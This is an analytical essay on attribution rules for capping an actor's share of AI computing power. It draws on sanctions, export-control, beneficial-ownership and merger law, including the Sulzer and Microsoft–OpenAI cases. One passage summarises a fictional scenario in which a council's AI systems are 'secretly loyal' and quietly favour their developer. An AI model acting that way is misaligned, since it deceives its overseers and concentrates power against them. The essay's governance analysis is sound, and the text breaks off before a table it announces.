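# Counting allies, proxies and AI agents toward a ceiling on one actor's power

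## The problem of counting what an actor controls but does not hold

A law or treaty that limits how much of something one party may have consists of a number and an *attribution rule*, which determines when one party's holdings count as another's. The rule has to account for companies that own other companies, states that have allies, and people who put property in a relative's name. Writers on AI governance have begun to discuss limits on the power that a single government or company may draw from AI, and any such limit would also need an attribution rule.

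A *ceiling* here is a limit on the share of some total that any one actor may hold. The *principal* is the actor whose share the authorities are counting, and others may hold or act on its behalf. Its *aggregate share* is what it holds directly plus everything the rule attributes to it.

If no attribution rule is in force, a principal that has reached its ceiling can still gain computing power. It can have a friendly company build the next data centre and then rent all of it on a long lease. The company holds the machines, but the principal decides what runs on them, and the official count does not change. The principal has to pay rent and accept some risk that the company will one day refuse it, but these drawbacks are probably small compared with going without the machines.

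An actor can also use much more than it owns without trying to evade a limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers use, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. In its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI ranks first for December 2025 with a median estimate of about 1.74 million, though its range overlaps widely with Google DeepMind's. OpenAI owns very little of that hardware and, like its rival Anthropic, rents from cloud providers. A ceiling that counted only what an actor owns would put OpenAI close to zero, even though it may be the largest user among AI developers.

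### Who worries about concentrated power, and what they propose

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts by observing that power is still spread out. She writes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. For the company figure, she compares Walmart's revenue of $680 billion with a world GDP of $110 trillion, which gives about 0.6%. Walmart's share of value added is even smaller, because revenue includes what it pays its suppliers. Hadshar doesn't show how she got the country figure, and at market exchange rates the United States is slightly above a quarter, so "about a quarter" would be safer.

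She worries that advanced AI could end this spread. An organisation with a large AI workforce needs fewer people to agree with it, income moves from workers to owners of capital, and a developer that automates its own research might pull far ahead of the rest. An actor that had more than half of world output and kept its technology to itself might outgrow everyone else combined. Hadshar calls such economic routes speculative.

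Her illustrative scenario contains an attribution problem, though she does not present it as one. A fictional company, Apex AI, takes three of the nine seats on a council that comes to direct hundreds of millions of AI workers. The council's AI systems all run on Apex's architecture and quietly favour Apex (writers on the subject call such systems secretly loyal), and executives of Apex and one other company end up steering every major decision. A rule based on seats would attribute none of the council's power to Apex, because Apex holds only a minority of them.

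In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt Max Weber's definition of power to mean an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including when others resist. If they are right, legal ownership matters only as far as it helps an actor secure those outcomes, and a count of what an actor owns is at best an indirect measure of its power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, argues that once AI systems run most of the economy and the military, power over them will be most of the power there is. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says he wants several companies in several countries to have roughly equal capabilities, and computing power to grow by no more than one doubling a year. The growth limit does little to change shares, because if everyone doubles,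 a leader with 60% still has 60%. Kokotajlo doubts that having several companies would be enough, since a dozen chief executives and three presidents might get together. His plan would also create cases that are hard to attribute. To keep the deal reversible, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, perhaps with an off switch that China controls. The attribution rule would determine whether that computing power counts as American, Mongolian or partly Chinese.

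Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) contains the nearest thing to an actual ceiling. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The paper's most ambitious case is a deal in which the United States and China fix their shares of future resources before either knows who will come out ahead. In its toy model, each side has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1, and each values resources by their logarithm. The base-10 logarithms of those outcomes are 4 and 0, which average 2, so for each side the gamble is equivalent to a certain 10² = 100 units. A guaranteed 5,000 each is far better for both. The expected gains from a deal shrink as the odds become clearer, which is the paper's argument for signing early.

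Such a split needs an attribution rule, just as a ceiling does. If the United States keeps to its 5,000 units while an ally with 500 more does whatever Washington asks, China has reason to complain, but a two-player model doesn't include the ally. Elsewhere, Forethought raises the idea of capping the fraction of future resources that anyone may own, as a general safeguard on early deals. It doesn't specify the cap or whose holdings would count toward it. The paper's 10% figure illustrates a different limit, on how much of their own future claim a person may stake.

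Other proposals limit computing power per AI system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would ban developing systems above a set limit. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on how fast a system may run. An actor could comply with both proposals and still own all the world's computers.

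No published proposal appears to both set a numerical ceiling on an actor's share of AI-enabled power and state whose holdings count toward it, though the literature is so new and scattered that one could easily have been missed. A plan for a joint AGI project gives states voting shares, but these are not holdings. Detailed rules for attributing holdings come from older fields such as sanctions law, broadcasting and arms control.

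### How rules attribute

An *ownership test* attributes a company's holdings to a shareholder once the shareholder's stake passes a stated percentage. If the threshold is 50%, everything a company holds counts toward the total of a firm that owns 51% of it, but not of a firm that owns 49%. Officials can apply the test by reading a share register, but lawyers can arrange stakes to stay below the threshold. A *control test* attributes a party's holdings to whoever can decide what that party does, whatever the stake. A lender with a veto over every large decision might count as the controller without owning any shares. This test is harder to avoid, but officials have to find out who really decides, and the parties may have good reasons not to tell them.

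Companies can own other companies through several layers, so applying either test often means tracing a chain up to the *ultimate parent*, the entity that no other entity controls. Some relationships have no such chain. A *nominee* holds something in its own name for someone else, and the register lists only the nominee. Parties *acting in concert* pursue a common plan by express or implied agreement, but they may be legally independent, and none need control another. A *directed agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks on a principal's instructions. It has no shareholders, so an ownership test can only be applied to the machines it runs on, which may belong to someone unconnected to the principal.

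Once a relationship meets the test, someone still has to decide how much to attribute. Suppose two firms own 60% and 40% of a third firm, which has 10,000 chips, and the rule applies to stakes of 30% or more. *Full counting* attributes everything the other party holds, so each owner gets all 10,000 chips. *Pro rata counting* attributes only the fraction that matches the stake, so the owners get 6,000 and 4,000. Pro rata counting suits profits, which are divided by stake, but it suits computing power less well because whoever controls the firm can generally use all 10,000 chips for one job.

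Full counting makes the two owners appear to have 20,000 chips between them when only 10,000 exist. This is *double counting*, which means counting the same resource more than once, toward one principal or several. Counting a resource toward several principals may be deliberate, and it does no harm as long as nobody expects the shares to add up to 100%. But it is a mistake to count a chip twice toward the same principal, for example once because the principal's subsidiary owns it and again because the principal's laboratory rents it.

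### Counting too little and counting too much

A rule that counts too little lets an actor evade the ceiling by renting a data centre, while one that counts too much treats independent parties as a single actor and can make an actor answer for machines it cannot use.

Much of Google's computing power is unavailable to its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other work, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from cloud companies including Google. A rule that counted all of Google's computing power as DeepMind's could therefore include machines that DeepMind's competitors are using.

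Some cases fall in between, and careful people can count them either way. Cloud companies sometimes run a developer's models on their own computers and sell the result to their own customers. The developer may be unable to move those computers to its own research, which is a reason to leave them out of its total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* follows the companies' own bookkeeping. Anthropic books all the revenue from such products and pays for the capacity, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, booked 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the capacity. Epoch AI says the choice may shift its estimates for these developers by around 10–25%. If an actor's count rose by 15%, a 22% share would become 25.3%, and the actor would break a law setting a 25% ceiling even if it had installed no new computers.

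Counting too much can also penalise alliances that a ceiling's designers would want to keep. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized states could develop competitive AI models by pooling computing power, talent and data. Such a pool would spread power more widely, but a strict rule on acting in concert would treat its members as one actor. The Forum puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China at 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Even a pool of all those countries would therefore fall under a 25% ceiling today. It could exceed the limit if the ceiling were much lower or a large partner joined.

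When partners are large, people disagree about which alliances deserve protection. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that "the US and its allies" stay ahead of authoritarian governments. A rule that added allied states together would count against the group that Anthropic wants to stay ahead, and a Chinese negotiator would presumably see that as the rule's purpose. The rule could also encourage a principal to take control of an ally's machines, since they would count toward the principal's ceiling either way.

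A rule widened to catch disguised subsidiaries will usually also cover some ordinary customers and friends. The number depends on the rule's details, which are easier to compare in an invented case with fixed numbers.

### State P and its associates

This example uses computing power as a measure of AI-enabled power and sets the ceiling at 25% of the world total. The measure is crude because it leaves out talent, data and armies, but it can be added up. State P and the parties around it hold the following shares.

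| Holder | Share of world computing power | Tie to State P |
|---|---|---|
| State P | 18% | P's direct holding |
| Company S | 4% | P owns 60% of S |
| Company T | 3% | S owns 50% of T |
| Laboratory L | 5% | P owns 27% of L, and L depends on P by contract |
| Company N | 2% | P owns no shares in N but runs it under contract |
| Rented computers, R | 3% | P's AI agents run on these machines, which P rents abroad |
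| State Q | 6% | Q is P's treaty ally |

The shares do not overlap. T's 3% is separate from S's 4%, and nobody else in the table owns the machines in R. The remaining 59% belongs to parties with no tie to P.

Real shares are more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share of all the AI computing power sold since 2022 at around 25%, which is already at the ceiling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. (Stead and Hobbs put over two-thirds under Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which is hard to reconcile with that count unless Meta and Oracle own very little.) Much of what these companies own is presumably also included in the 75% that the Paris Peace Forum gives the United States, so a ceiling that applied to both states and companies would count many of the same chips twice.

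If the rule attributes nothing, P's aggregate share is 18%, and P may add 7 percentage points. If the rule attributes everything in the table, the share is 41%, and P must shed 16 points or loosen its ties to some of the others.

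## Ownership thresholds in sanctions, export controls and beneficial-ownership law

Four of State P's six associates are companies or laboratories, and lawyers usually decide whether a company's holdings belong to someone else by checking who owns its shares. The test depends on the branch of law. US sanctions apply to a company once people on the sanctions lists together own at least half of it. Money-laundering investigators look for a human owner, and will trace a 25% stake through several companies to find one.

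### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps lists of "blocked persons", the people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they may not trade. A blocked person could get around a list of names by registering a new company, so under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is also blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not listed.

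OFAC adds together the stakes of different blocked persons, even if they have no connection to each other. Three of them holding 20%, 20% and 10% of a company bring it to the 50% threshold. This suits sanctions, which are meant to keep money from all of them, but it works less well for a ceiling on one actor's power. If two rival states each own 25% of a chip company, their stakes add up to 50%, but that doesn't settle which state's total should increase. Adding stakes is useful for a ceiling when they belong to the same principal, such as 30% held through one subsidiary and 20% through another.

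As a numerical example of indirect stakes, suppose that X is a blocked person and that no other blocked person owns any part of these companies.

| Company | Who owns its shares | Stake OFAC attributes to X | Blocked? | X's stake by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X owns 50% | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| B | A owns 50% | 50% | Yes | 25% |
| C | X owns 10%, B owns 40% | 50% | Yes | 20% |
| D | X owns 49% | 49% | No | 49% |
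| E | D owns 100% | 0% | No | 49% |

An official applying the rule starts at the top of the ownership chain and, for each company, adds up the shares held by X and by any company already marked as blocked. If the sum reaches 50%, that company is blocked too, and every share it owns in the next company counts as X's. The rows for A and B follow an example in which OFAC explains that X indirectly owns 50% of B, although multiplying the two stakes would give 25%.

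*OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons*, a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains that if blocked persons own less than 50% of a company, the shares that company holds are left out of all later ownership calculations. Not even a proportional fraction is attributed to the minority owner, so E is not sanctioned.

The results look odd if ownership is a claim on money. X would get 20% of C's dividends and 49% of E's, yet only C is blocked. They make more sense if the threshold is a rough stand-in for control, since whoever has a majority of A can generally decide how A votes its shares in B. (An owner with exactly 50% can only block decisions, so the rule is slightly strict on this point.)

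However, control is not part of the test. In one of Cleary Gottlieb's examples, a blocked person owns 45% of a company and also controls it, and the company still isn't blocked. OFAC tries to make up for this by advising Americans to be careful with companies that blocked persons may control by other means, because it may add those companies to the list later. In 2014 a few sanctions programmes, such as those on Cuba and Sudan, also covered more companies on grounds such as control.

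OFAC can use a crude ownership threshold because it can add any company that falls below it to the sanctions list. A treaty ceiling would need an official with the same discretion, and it is hard to think of one whom both the United States and China would trust.

### Sulzer's two sales

In early April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg and his holding company, Renova. Renova owned around 63% of Sulzer, a Swiss maker of industrial pumps, according to Swissinfo's *Sulzer ‘free from US sanctions’ after share buyback*, so the sanctions blocked Sulzer as well.

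On Sunday, April 8, Sulzer agreed to buy five million of its own shares from Renova. Renova's representatives on the board abstained, and Sulzer (2018) promised to pay only once it had legal confirmation that doing so would not expose it to sanctions. OFAC licensed the transfer on April 11. The next day, Sulzer announced that Renova's stake had fallen to 48.83% and that Sulzer was no longer blocked (*Transfer of shares completed*, 2018).

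The Treasury approved the sale, so it wasn't evasion in the legal sense, and the Treasury may have been glad to see Vekselberg's stake shrink. Still, a sale of less than 15% of the shares changed the status of the whole company. The buyer was Sulzer itself, which ended up with 15.24% of its own shares and could not vote them under Swiss law. Renova's 48.83% made up 57.6% of the remaining 84.76%. If OFAC had counted only shares that could vote, Renova would have remained the majority owner, though sanctions or private agreements may well have limited what it could do with its votes.

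Four years later, Sulzer faced a rule with no ownership threshold. A Polish law of April 2022 let the interior minister freeze the assets of anyone with personal, organisational, economic or financial ties to supporters of Russia's war on Ukraine. That month the minister listed Sulzer's Polish wastewater-pump subsidiary because of its links to Vekselberg. Sulzer objected in a statement that Vekselberg had "no control or ownership of any Sulzer entity", though it also called him a minority shareholder (Euronews, 2022). Euronews reported that by late May the company had started to wind down its Polish business.

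In 2022 the minister twice refused to delist the subsidiary. He held that Sulzer's arguments concerned only formal limits on Vekselberg's influence over the parent company, and that these limits left the ties in place. In August 2023 Sulzer sold 51% of the subsidiary to a company called Project MAPA for one Swiss franc. The subsidiary explained that the business had negative value by then. The next month the Polish Ministry of the Interior and Administration (2023) delisted it on the ground that Vekselberg was no longer its beneficial owner. Sulzer still had 49%, and Vekselberg's stake in Sulzer was not part of the sale. Although the Polish test was much broader than OFAC's, reducing Sulzer's stake to 49% was enough to avoid being caught by it too.

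### The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a separate list, the Entity List, of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods. Until September 2025 the list had no ownership rule, so it covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed them by name. BIS complained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could set up new firms to get around the list, and that it then had to publish further rules to add those firms.

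The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, copied almost all of the Treasury's test. It covered any foreign company in which listed companies owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together, and it applied through chains of ownership in the same way. BIS defended the 50% figure mostly by saying that exporters were already checking for it under the Treasury's rule. It also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

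Where a company's owners face different restrictions, BIS went further than the Treasury by applying the strictest ones. In its example, Company A needs a licence for everything and can expect a refusal, while Company B faces lighter rules. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so C comes under A's terms. The result would be the same if A owned 15% and B owned 35%. A's terms also apply to a fourth company that is half owned by C. The law firm Baker McKenzie identified this approach as the way in which the rule was broader than the Treasury's.

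BIS also dealt with stakes of unknown size, in what it calls Red Flag 29. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of its customer but cannot find out how much, it must clear up the doubt, get a licence or find an exemption before it ships anything. Liability is strict, so an exporter can be liable even for an honest mistake.

The designers of a ceiling could borrow this default. If a principal had a stake of unknown size in a company, the company's machines would count toward the principal's total until someone showed the stake was small. Principals would gain less from hiding their stakes, but the default would burden honest firms in countries with poor company registers.

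In other respects the rule was narrow. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* points out that it left out American companies even when a listed company owned most of them, and that board seats or management rights did not trigger it. BIS treated a large minority stake or an overlapping board as a reason for an exporter to look more closely. A foreign affiliate could also ask BIS for an exclusion. (BIS's newest chip rule depends on something else, the place where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.)

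The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it as part of a trade truce. In return, China suspended its new export controls on rare earth minerals. The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) stopped the rule from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026 for listed companies everywhere, not only Chinese ones. Shortly before the rule was due to return, the two governments extended the truce by two months, to January 10, 2027, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to the same date. The rule will return then unless BIS acts again, and the National Law Review expects it to remain a negotiating tool either way.

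If State P's ceiling depended on an attribution rule that one government could suspend, P's aggregate share would fall when that government suspended the rule and rise again when it restored it, even if P had bought and sold nothing. A treaty's parties would presumably want the rule in the treaty itself, so that changing it would require everyone's consent.

### Finding the human owner

OFAC starts with a party it has already sanctioned and identifies the companies that party owns. Money-laundering investigators often work in the other direction, from a company to the person who ultimately owns or controls it, known in law as the beneficial owner. The share register may list only a nominee or another company, and the owner behind that name may also be a nominee or a company.

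The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024, most of which applies from July 2027, makes anyone with 25% or more of a company's shares or votes a beneficial owner. For indirect stakes, it requires multiplying the percentages along each chain and adding up the chains. Suppose a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns 30% of a laboratory, and she also owns 8% of the laboratory directly. The chain gives her 0.60 × 0.30 = 18%, and the direct 8% brings her total to 26%, which makes her a beneficial owner even though neither stake would have been enough alone.

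Multiplying stakes along a chain of companies shrinks them quickly. If a person owns half of a company that owns half of a second, which owns half of a third, the person's stakes are 50%, 25% and 12.5%, and the last is under the threshold. OFAC's method would block all three companies.

The regulation has a control test alongside the ownership test. Control can come from owning more than half of the shares, from the right to appoint most of the board, from a veto over important decisions, or from informal agreements, family ties and nominees. When a chain mixes ownership and control, a person is a beneficial owner if they control a company that owns 25% or more of the target, or own 25% or more of a company that controls the target, even if multiplying the stakes along the chain gives less than 25%.

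The Polish sale shows why the extra tests matter. After the sale, the register named two people as the subsidiary's beneficial owners, each with 35% of Project MAPA. Since Project MAPA owned 51% of the subsidiary, multiplying the stakes gives each person only 17.85%. But each held more than a quarter of the company that controlled the subsidiary, so the EU's new rules would also count them as beneficial owners. If Vekselberg still held 48.83% of Sulzer, as he did in 2018, the sale reduced his multiplied stake in the subsidiary from 48.83% to 23.9%, just under the threshold. Without calculating these stakes, the ministry relied on the change of majority owner, the register and the advice of two other government agencies.

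Britain has kept a public register of "people with significant control" since 2016. It covers anyone with more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, the right to appoint or remove most of its board, or significant influence over it in some other way. The law treats shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person the nominee holds them for.

Under British law, a person indirectly holds the shares a company holds if he has a majority stake in that company, either directly or through a chain of majority stakes. Suppose a man owns 40% of a holding company that owns all of a laboratory. Multiplying the stakes gives him 40% of the laboratory, which is enough under the EU regulation. British law does not multiply stakes, and he has no majority in the holding company, so its shares in the laboratory do not count as his. The laboratory's entry would normally name the holding company, and a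 reader would have to look up that company to find him.

Owners can also split a stake. Five siblings with 20% each all fall below 25%. British law adds their shares together if they have agreed to coordinate their votes, and the EU regulation lists family ties among the possible means of control. Both rules depend on someone discovering the arrangement. There is also nothing special about 25%. US futures regulators start attributing positions at 10%, and the European Commission may lower the EU threshold for riskier companies.

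The United States has largely stopped collecting this information. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, including anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but they no longer had to name owners who were US persons. A ceiling that relied on national registers to find nominees would have a large gap in the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

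Beneficial-ownership tests also identify people, but a ceiling needs a quantity. If four people each own 25% of a laboratory, counting all its machines toward each owner would count them four times. With a 50% threshold, they would be counted at most twice. The tests also trace ownership to a human being, which is too far if the ceiling applies to states or companies, so officials would have to stop at the right level.

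### Ownership chains across the world economy

In *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston, then at ETH Zurich, traced ownership chains worldwide. They identified 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database of companies and shareholders, then followed the shareholdings that led to and from them. The resulting network contained about 600,000 companies and people, with about a million ownership links.

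The researchers then had to turn shares into control, and they tried several methods, including a form of pro rata counting and full counting with a threshold of just over 50%. They measured each company's size by its revenue and added up the revenue that each shareholder controlled through every chain below it. Some companies own parts of one another in a loop, so following the chain could count the same revenue repeatedly. The researchers wrote an algorithm to prevent this.

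"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the revenue of the transnational corporations in its sample. A central group of 1,347 companies owned many stakes in one another, and three quarters of them were financial firms. Within this group, 147 companies held nearly 40% of the control and had almost complete control over themselves.

Yaneer Bar-Yam, who studies complex systems, objected in *New Scientist* that year that owning shares isn't always the same as control, because fund managers hold most shares and may or may not have a say in what the companies do. Banks and fund managers fill the top of the study's ranking, and much of what they hold belongs to their clients. The researchers knew of the problem but argued that such investors can still vote and press managers in private, while accepting that the evidence was mixed. They did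 not show that the 147 companies act together.

For a ceiling on AI-enabled power, the objection seems mostly right. Suppose a fund manager owns 8% of each of the five cloud companies that, by Epoch AI's count, own 71% of the world's AI computing power. Pro rata counting attributes 0.08 × 71 = 5.7% of the world total to the fund manager, nearly as much as to State Q. The fund manager can vote on who sits on the companies' boards, but it cannot run anything on their machines. Pro rata counting can also attribute far too little to an owner. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta's shares, but his shares carry extra votes that give him a majority of the votes and control of all of Meta's computers. A pro rata rule would attribute only about an eighth of those computers to him.

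### State P's score

Shares alone can put State P at its 25% ceiling, under it or over it.

| Rule | Sum | P's aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting, 50% threshold | 18 + 4 + 3 | 25% |
| Pro rata counting, no threshold | 18 + 2.4 + 0.9 + 1.35 | 22.65% |
| Full counting, 25% threshold | 18 + 4 + 3 + 5 | 30% |

With a 50% threshold, P owns enough of S for all of S's 4% to count, and S owns exactly 50% of T, so T's 3% counts too. P is then at the ceiling and cannot add any machines. But if P sells 11% of S's shares and keeps 49%, neither company counts toward its total, because P owns T only through S. Its total drops to 18%, and it may build another 7 points of its own. P probably still chooses S's board if the other 51% is spread among many small shareholders.

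Pro rata counting adds 60% of S's 4% to P's total, or 2.4 points. P's stake in T is 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%, which adds 30% of T's 3%, or 0.9 points. Laboratory L adds 27% of 5%, or 1.35 points. Selling the same 11% of S would now lower P's total by only about 0.6 points, so P has little reason to arrange its stakes around a threshold. The drawback is that P has 2.35 points of room below the ceiling even though it can direct all the machines in S and probably those in T.

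With a 25% threshold, L counts toward P's total because P owns 27% of it. T still counts under either method. Multiplying the stakes gives P 30% of T, while the British method treats S's 50% stake in T as P's. P's total is now 5 points over the ceiling. P can bring the total back to 25% by selling 3% of L's shares, which takes its stake in L below the threshold, but L would still depend on P by contract.

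Company N's 2%, the rented computers' 3% and State Q's 6% count for nothing at any threshold, because P owns no shares in them.

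## Control by contract: Microsoft and OpenAI

An ownership test leaves out Laboratory L's contract with State P, which may give P more influence than its 27% stake does. Merger authorities must consider such contracts, because a company that finances or supplies another can sometimes steer it without owning a majority. From December 2023 to March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI in this way. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no right to appoint a director.

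### Influence, control and the power to block

The CMA can review a deal only if it brings two businesses under common ownership or control, and UK law recognises three levels of control. *Material influence* is the ability to affect another company's commercial policy, such as its budget, senior appointments or major investments, without being able to dictate it. *De facto control* is the ability to determine that policy without holding a majority of the votes. *Legal control* generally means holding more than half of the votes. A buyer may face a new review each time it moves up a level.

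The CMA's guidance on these tests, *Mergers* (2025), explains that a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can generally block special resolutions, which companies often need for large decisions such as selling important assets. The CMA will probably treat a stake that large as material influence. Below 25% it usually looks for something more, such as a board seat, and it has rarely found material influence below 15%. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *The revolution will be consulted upon beforehand* (2025) gives two cases between 15% and 25%, BSkyB's 17.9% stake in its rival broadcaster ITV and Amazon's stake of about 16% in the delivery company Deliveroo.

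A supply contract can also give a supplier material influence over its customer. In the CMA's main example, a company buys all or most of an important input from one supplier and cannot easily get it elsewhere, so the supplier could threaten to withhold it unless the company adopts a particular policy. The supplier must also be able to use this dependence to affect the company's strategic decisions, but the CMA doesn't have to show that the supplier has done so.

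De facto control is likely when a shareholder casts more than half of the votes at a typical meeting. A shareholder with 40% of the shares casts 57% of the votes (40/70) if only 70% of the shares are voted. Other routes to de facto control are harder to define, and the CMA says there is no "bright line" between de facto control and material influence.

The European Union's single test for control is whether one company can exercise *decisive influence* over another, through shares, contracts or any other means. Two parents that each own half of a company and must agree on its budget and business plan have joint control of it. A single shareholder that can veto such decisions but cannot impose its own has what EU lawyers call negative control. Vetoes that only protect an investor's money, such as a veto over winding up the company, do not count as control.

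Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026) describes decisive influence as a higher threshold than material influence, which it usually is. But decisive influence isn't equivalent to de facto control, because the CMA reserves de facto control for those who can determine policy and treats the power to veto policies as a form of influence. A shareholder whose only power was to veto budgets would probably control the company under EU law but only influence it under UK law.

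### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, an undisclosed sum in 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and another large sum in October 2024. A non-profit controlled OpenAI's management throughout. Microsoft's early agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never used the right, and the 2023 agreements did not include it. The CMA and Microsoft agreed that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had since acquired de facto control.

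It opened the inquiry because of events in one week of November 2023. On November 17 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Two days later Microsoft said it had hired Altman to lead a new research laboratory. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any who wanted to join. On November 21 OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change.

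After reading the companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. Microsoft had no part in Altman's dismissal and little direct contact with the board afterwards. It gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and they were not decisive. However, the CMA accepted that Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's active support.

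Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure favoured outcomes. By that definition, the week's events are evidence that Microsoft had a good deal of power over OpenAI, since it backed Altman against the board and the board lost. But OpenAI's staff and executives wanted the same outcome, so it is hard to say how much Microsoft contributed. Microsoft's offer of jobs to all the staff presumably made their threat to leave more credible.

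### Money, computing power and technology

The CMA looked at three possible sources of control, beginning with Microsoft's funding. Microsoft's formal vetoes were mostly the usual protections for an investor, but it was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers. The CMA also found instances where Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. But there were signs that this influence had limits. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft when it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. The non-profit's board had grown from four members to ten, and Microsoft had given up a non-voting observer's seat after about seven months.

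Microsoft had more leverage over OpenAI as its supplier of computing power. It was the exclusive supplier for several years, while OpenAI's needs were growing fast. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use this position to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that OpenAI had found it harder to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

On January 21, 2025, six weeks before the CMA's decision, Microsoft announced looser terms. It now had a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go to other suppliers for whatever Microsoft did not provide. It also let OpenAI build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training, which made possible the Stargate project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's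 models.

Microsoft's third source of influence was an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, which let only the two companies exploit most of it. The exceptions included rights relating to AGI. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Microsoft had cited OpenAI's deal with Apple as a sign of OpenAI's independence, but the CMA noted that Microsoft seemed content with that deal. The deal is therefore weak evidence of independence, because a company under someone's control can still do things its controller doesn't mind.

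OpenAI's conduct was better evidence of how much control Microsoft had. OpenAI developed its models independently, and it had found new investors and new suppliers of computing power against Microsoft's interests. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had also launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy.

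The law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?* draws the lesson for other investors that it helps to have concrete examples of the smaller company acting against the larger one's interests. A principal P under a ceiling could apply the same lesson by letting L make a few visible choices that did little harm to P's interests, so that L would look independent when officials examined it.

Outsiders cannot fully check the CMA's reasoning, because the published decision leaves out many details. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. It later described Microsoft's potential levers over five critical inputs, with examples, but the public version doesn't name the inputs. OpenAI was renegotiating with Microsoft at the time and may have had its own reasons to change its account.

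### Why the new terms mattered, and what critics made of the decision

The CMA reached its conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing power. It did not say what it would have decided without them. Exclusive supply had been one of the best arguments for control, so a decision in December 2024 would at least have been closer. Macfarlanes says the companies may have changed some terms partly in response to the inquiry.

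The campaign group Foxglove saw political pressure behind the outcome. In January 2025 the government, which wanted regulators to promote growth, had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon UK on an interim basis. According to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, Foxglove's Rosa Curling complained that the CMA had sat on the case for more than a year and then cleared it within weeks of the new chair's arrival. The change in the supply terms is enough to explain a finding in 2025, and the CMA had closed similar AI cases under the previous chair, though the timing gives Foxglove's view some support. The delay did help Microsoft, because it gave the companies time to change those terms.

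Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said the partnership had not received "a clean bill of health". The CMA found no change of control, so it had no jurisdiction and never decided whether the partnership harmed competition.

The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion earlier. Margrethe Vestager, then its competition chief, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

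### From 2025 to 2026

The two companies have since loosened their ties further. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that it would hold about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company (Microsoft, 2025), and in April 2026 it described another set of terms (Microsoft, 2026). Azure, in the table below, is Microsoft's cloud service.

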